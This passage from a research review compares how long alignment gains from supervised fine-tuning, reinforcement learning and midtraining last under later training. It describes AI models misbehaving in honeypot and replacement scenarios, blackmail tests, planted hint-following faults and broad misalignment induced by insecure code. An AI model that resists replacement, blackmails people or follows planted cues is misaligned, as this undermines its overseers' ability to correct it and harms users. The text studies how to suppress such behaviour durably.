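They then trained all four with RL on tasks that reward harmlessness. The versions trained on documents and high-quality examples kept their advantage throughout, both in honeypot scenarios and on a broader automated assessment. RL improved the baseline too, but it did not make up for the missing supervised training. The gains from documents, examples and RL were additive, and combining all three produced the best final model.

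RL did not consistently outperform SFT in these experiments. Anthropic used some of its honeypot-style prompts in both SFT and RL and reports similar effects, but gives no figures. RL improved the models' factual recall of the constitution but not how well their open-ended answers agreed with it, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

RL scores a model's own responses, but it still needs prompts that cover the situations the model will face. Kutasov and colleagues took Anthropic's chat-based safety tasks and left the user's request unchanged, but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that were never useful for the task. Training on a mixture that included these versions made behaviour in the honeypot scenarios improve faster.

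These tests favoured the supervised training in one respect, because the RL that followed also rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested what happens when the later training has nothing to do with safety. It trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. A third copy received no such documents. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

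The documents came from the same collection that *Alignment Pretraining* had used. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject matter, the model trained on documents about good AIs did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, as expected, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic chat tests, these two models mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, all three had similar average scores.

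OpenAI suggests that training on documents about either good or bad alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model and help it learn good behaviour later. The reasoning training improved results on every chat test except blackmail, although it included no safety training. In this experiment, more RL had a larger effect than the choice of documents.

The two companies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments differed. Anthropic's documents explained a set of principles, and its later training supported those principles. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs choosing good or bad actions, and nothing in its later training reinforced the lesson. OpenAI also didn't test demonstrations of safe behaviour, so its result is weak evidence of how well their effects would last. Together, the results suggest that gains from supervised training last better through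 RL when RL rewards the same behaviour, but no one has yet tested this by varying only the rewards.

### Supervised gains after more fine-tuning

Later SFT can be more destructive than RL was in Anthropic's tests. De la Fuente and Conmy took two Qwen3-32B models that Li and colleagues had trained to accept replacement, one with the explanatory documents and one without. They fine-tuned both on ordinary, harmless prompts paired with the original Qwen3-32B's answers.

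At its worst point, the model without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement over the original, compared with 39% for the model with them. If, hypothetically, alignment training had cut misbehaviour from 50% to 5%, an 88% loss would bring it back up to about 45%, and a 39% loss to about 23%. Both models got better at science questions, so a developer who tested only their abilities would have missed this decline in alignment.

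Mixing the model's own ordinary answers into the alignment training from the start also made the behaviour last longer. These results are only a rough guide because the main comparison used one training run per model. De la Fuente and Conmy did not test RL as the later stage or as the way to teach the behaviour initially.

A study from November 2026 compares the two methods directly. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, first gave models a known fault, then tried to remove it. One group of models learned to follow planted hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. The other learned to write insecure code and became broadly misaligned as a result. He and colleagues gave each repair method the same number of prompts and training updates:

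- SFT used good responses. For the hint-following models, these answered the question correctly despite the hint.
- A supervised control, Prefix-SFT, used examples that start with part of a bad response and then correct it.
- GRPO was the standard RL method.
- PEARL, the paper's new method, is a version of GRPO that also makes the model continue from partway through bad responses, and scores how well it recovers.

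They then stress-tested the repaired models with further training, some of it designed to bring the fault back and some of it harmless.

SFT and GRPO were about equally good at stopping OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from following misleading hints. The rate at which a hint turned a right answer into the planted wrong one fell from 70.3% to 5.9% with SFT and 6.6% with GRPO. After the hardest stress test, the rates were 35.5% and 36.3%. PEARL did better, at 2.0% before the test and 21.8% after it. RL alone therefore gave no clear advantage over SFT on this fault, for which the researchers could write examples of exactly the right behaviour.

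On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone failed because the model produced too few good responses to learn from. Hints still misled the model 74.8% of the time, and its accuracy on questions without hints dropped to 25.1%. A short round of SFT before GRPO solved this problem, though accuracy remained below that of SFT alone. SFT was also more robust than PEARL under the hardest stress test on this model.

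RL had a much clearer advantage against broad misalignment. No single cue triggers broad misalignment, so the researchers could not target it precisely and instead used 500 general safety examples written by a Claude Opus model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from gpt-oss-20b, which was 29.5% before any repair.

| Repair method | Straight after repair | After the hardest stress test |
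|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| GRPO alone | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| SFT, then PEARL | 1.0% | Under 2% |
| PEARL alone | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In this case, starting with SFT made the RL methods slightly less effective. The supervised control used recovery examples adapted from Qi and colleagues, but more than 12% of its answers were still misaligned after the hardest test, so examples of recovery were not enough here. The RL-trained model seems to have benefited from attempting its own recoveries and having them scored.

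The comparison still gave RL more information. GRPO and PEARL generated several responses to each prompt and had GPT-4o mini score them, while SFT had one fixed response per prompt. GPT-4o mini also judged the final results, which could favour models trained on its scores. He et al. checked this with other judges. With a large Qwen model as judge, the share of misaligned answers rose from 8.3% to 13.3% after SFT and from 1.4% to 6.5% after SFT and GRPO, but stayed at 0.5% after SFT and PEARL. The methods ranked in the same order as with GPT-4o mini, so the choice of judge doesn't explain PEARL's advantage.

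Further training on harmless data hardly affected the repair of broad misalignment, and in the SFT model it reduced misaligned answers from 3.6% to 0.9%. This seems at odds with de la Fuente and Conmy's finding that harmless data can erase aligned behaviour. One explanation for both results is that ordinary fine-tuning moves a model back towards how it behaved before the special training. This would help gpt-oss-20b, which was not broadly misaligned originally, but it would undo the alignment training of Qwen3-32B, which originally often misbehaved in the replacement scenario. Hint-following in gpt-oss-20b shows the same tendency. The original model followed hints 26.1% of the time, and harmless training raised the rate from 5.9% to 11.1% after SFT and from 6.6% to 12.4% after GRPO.
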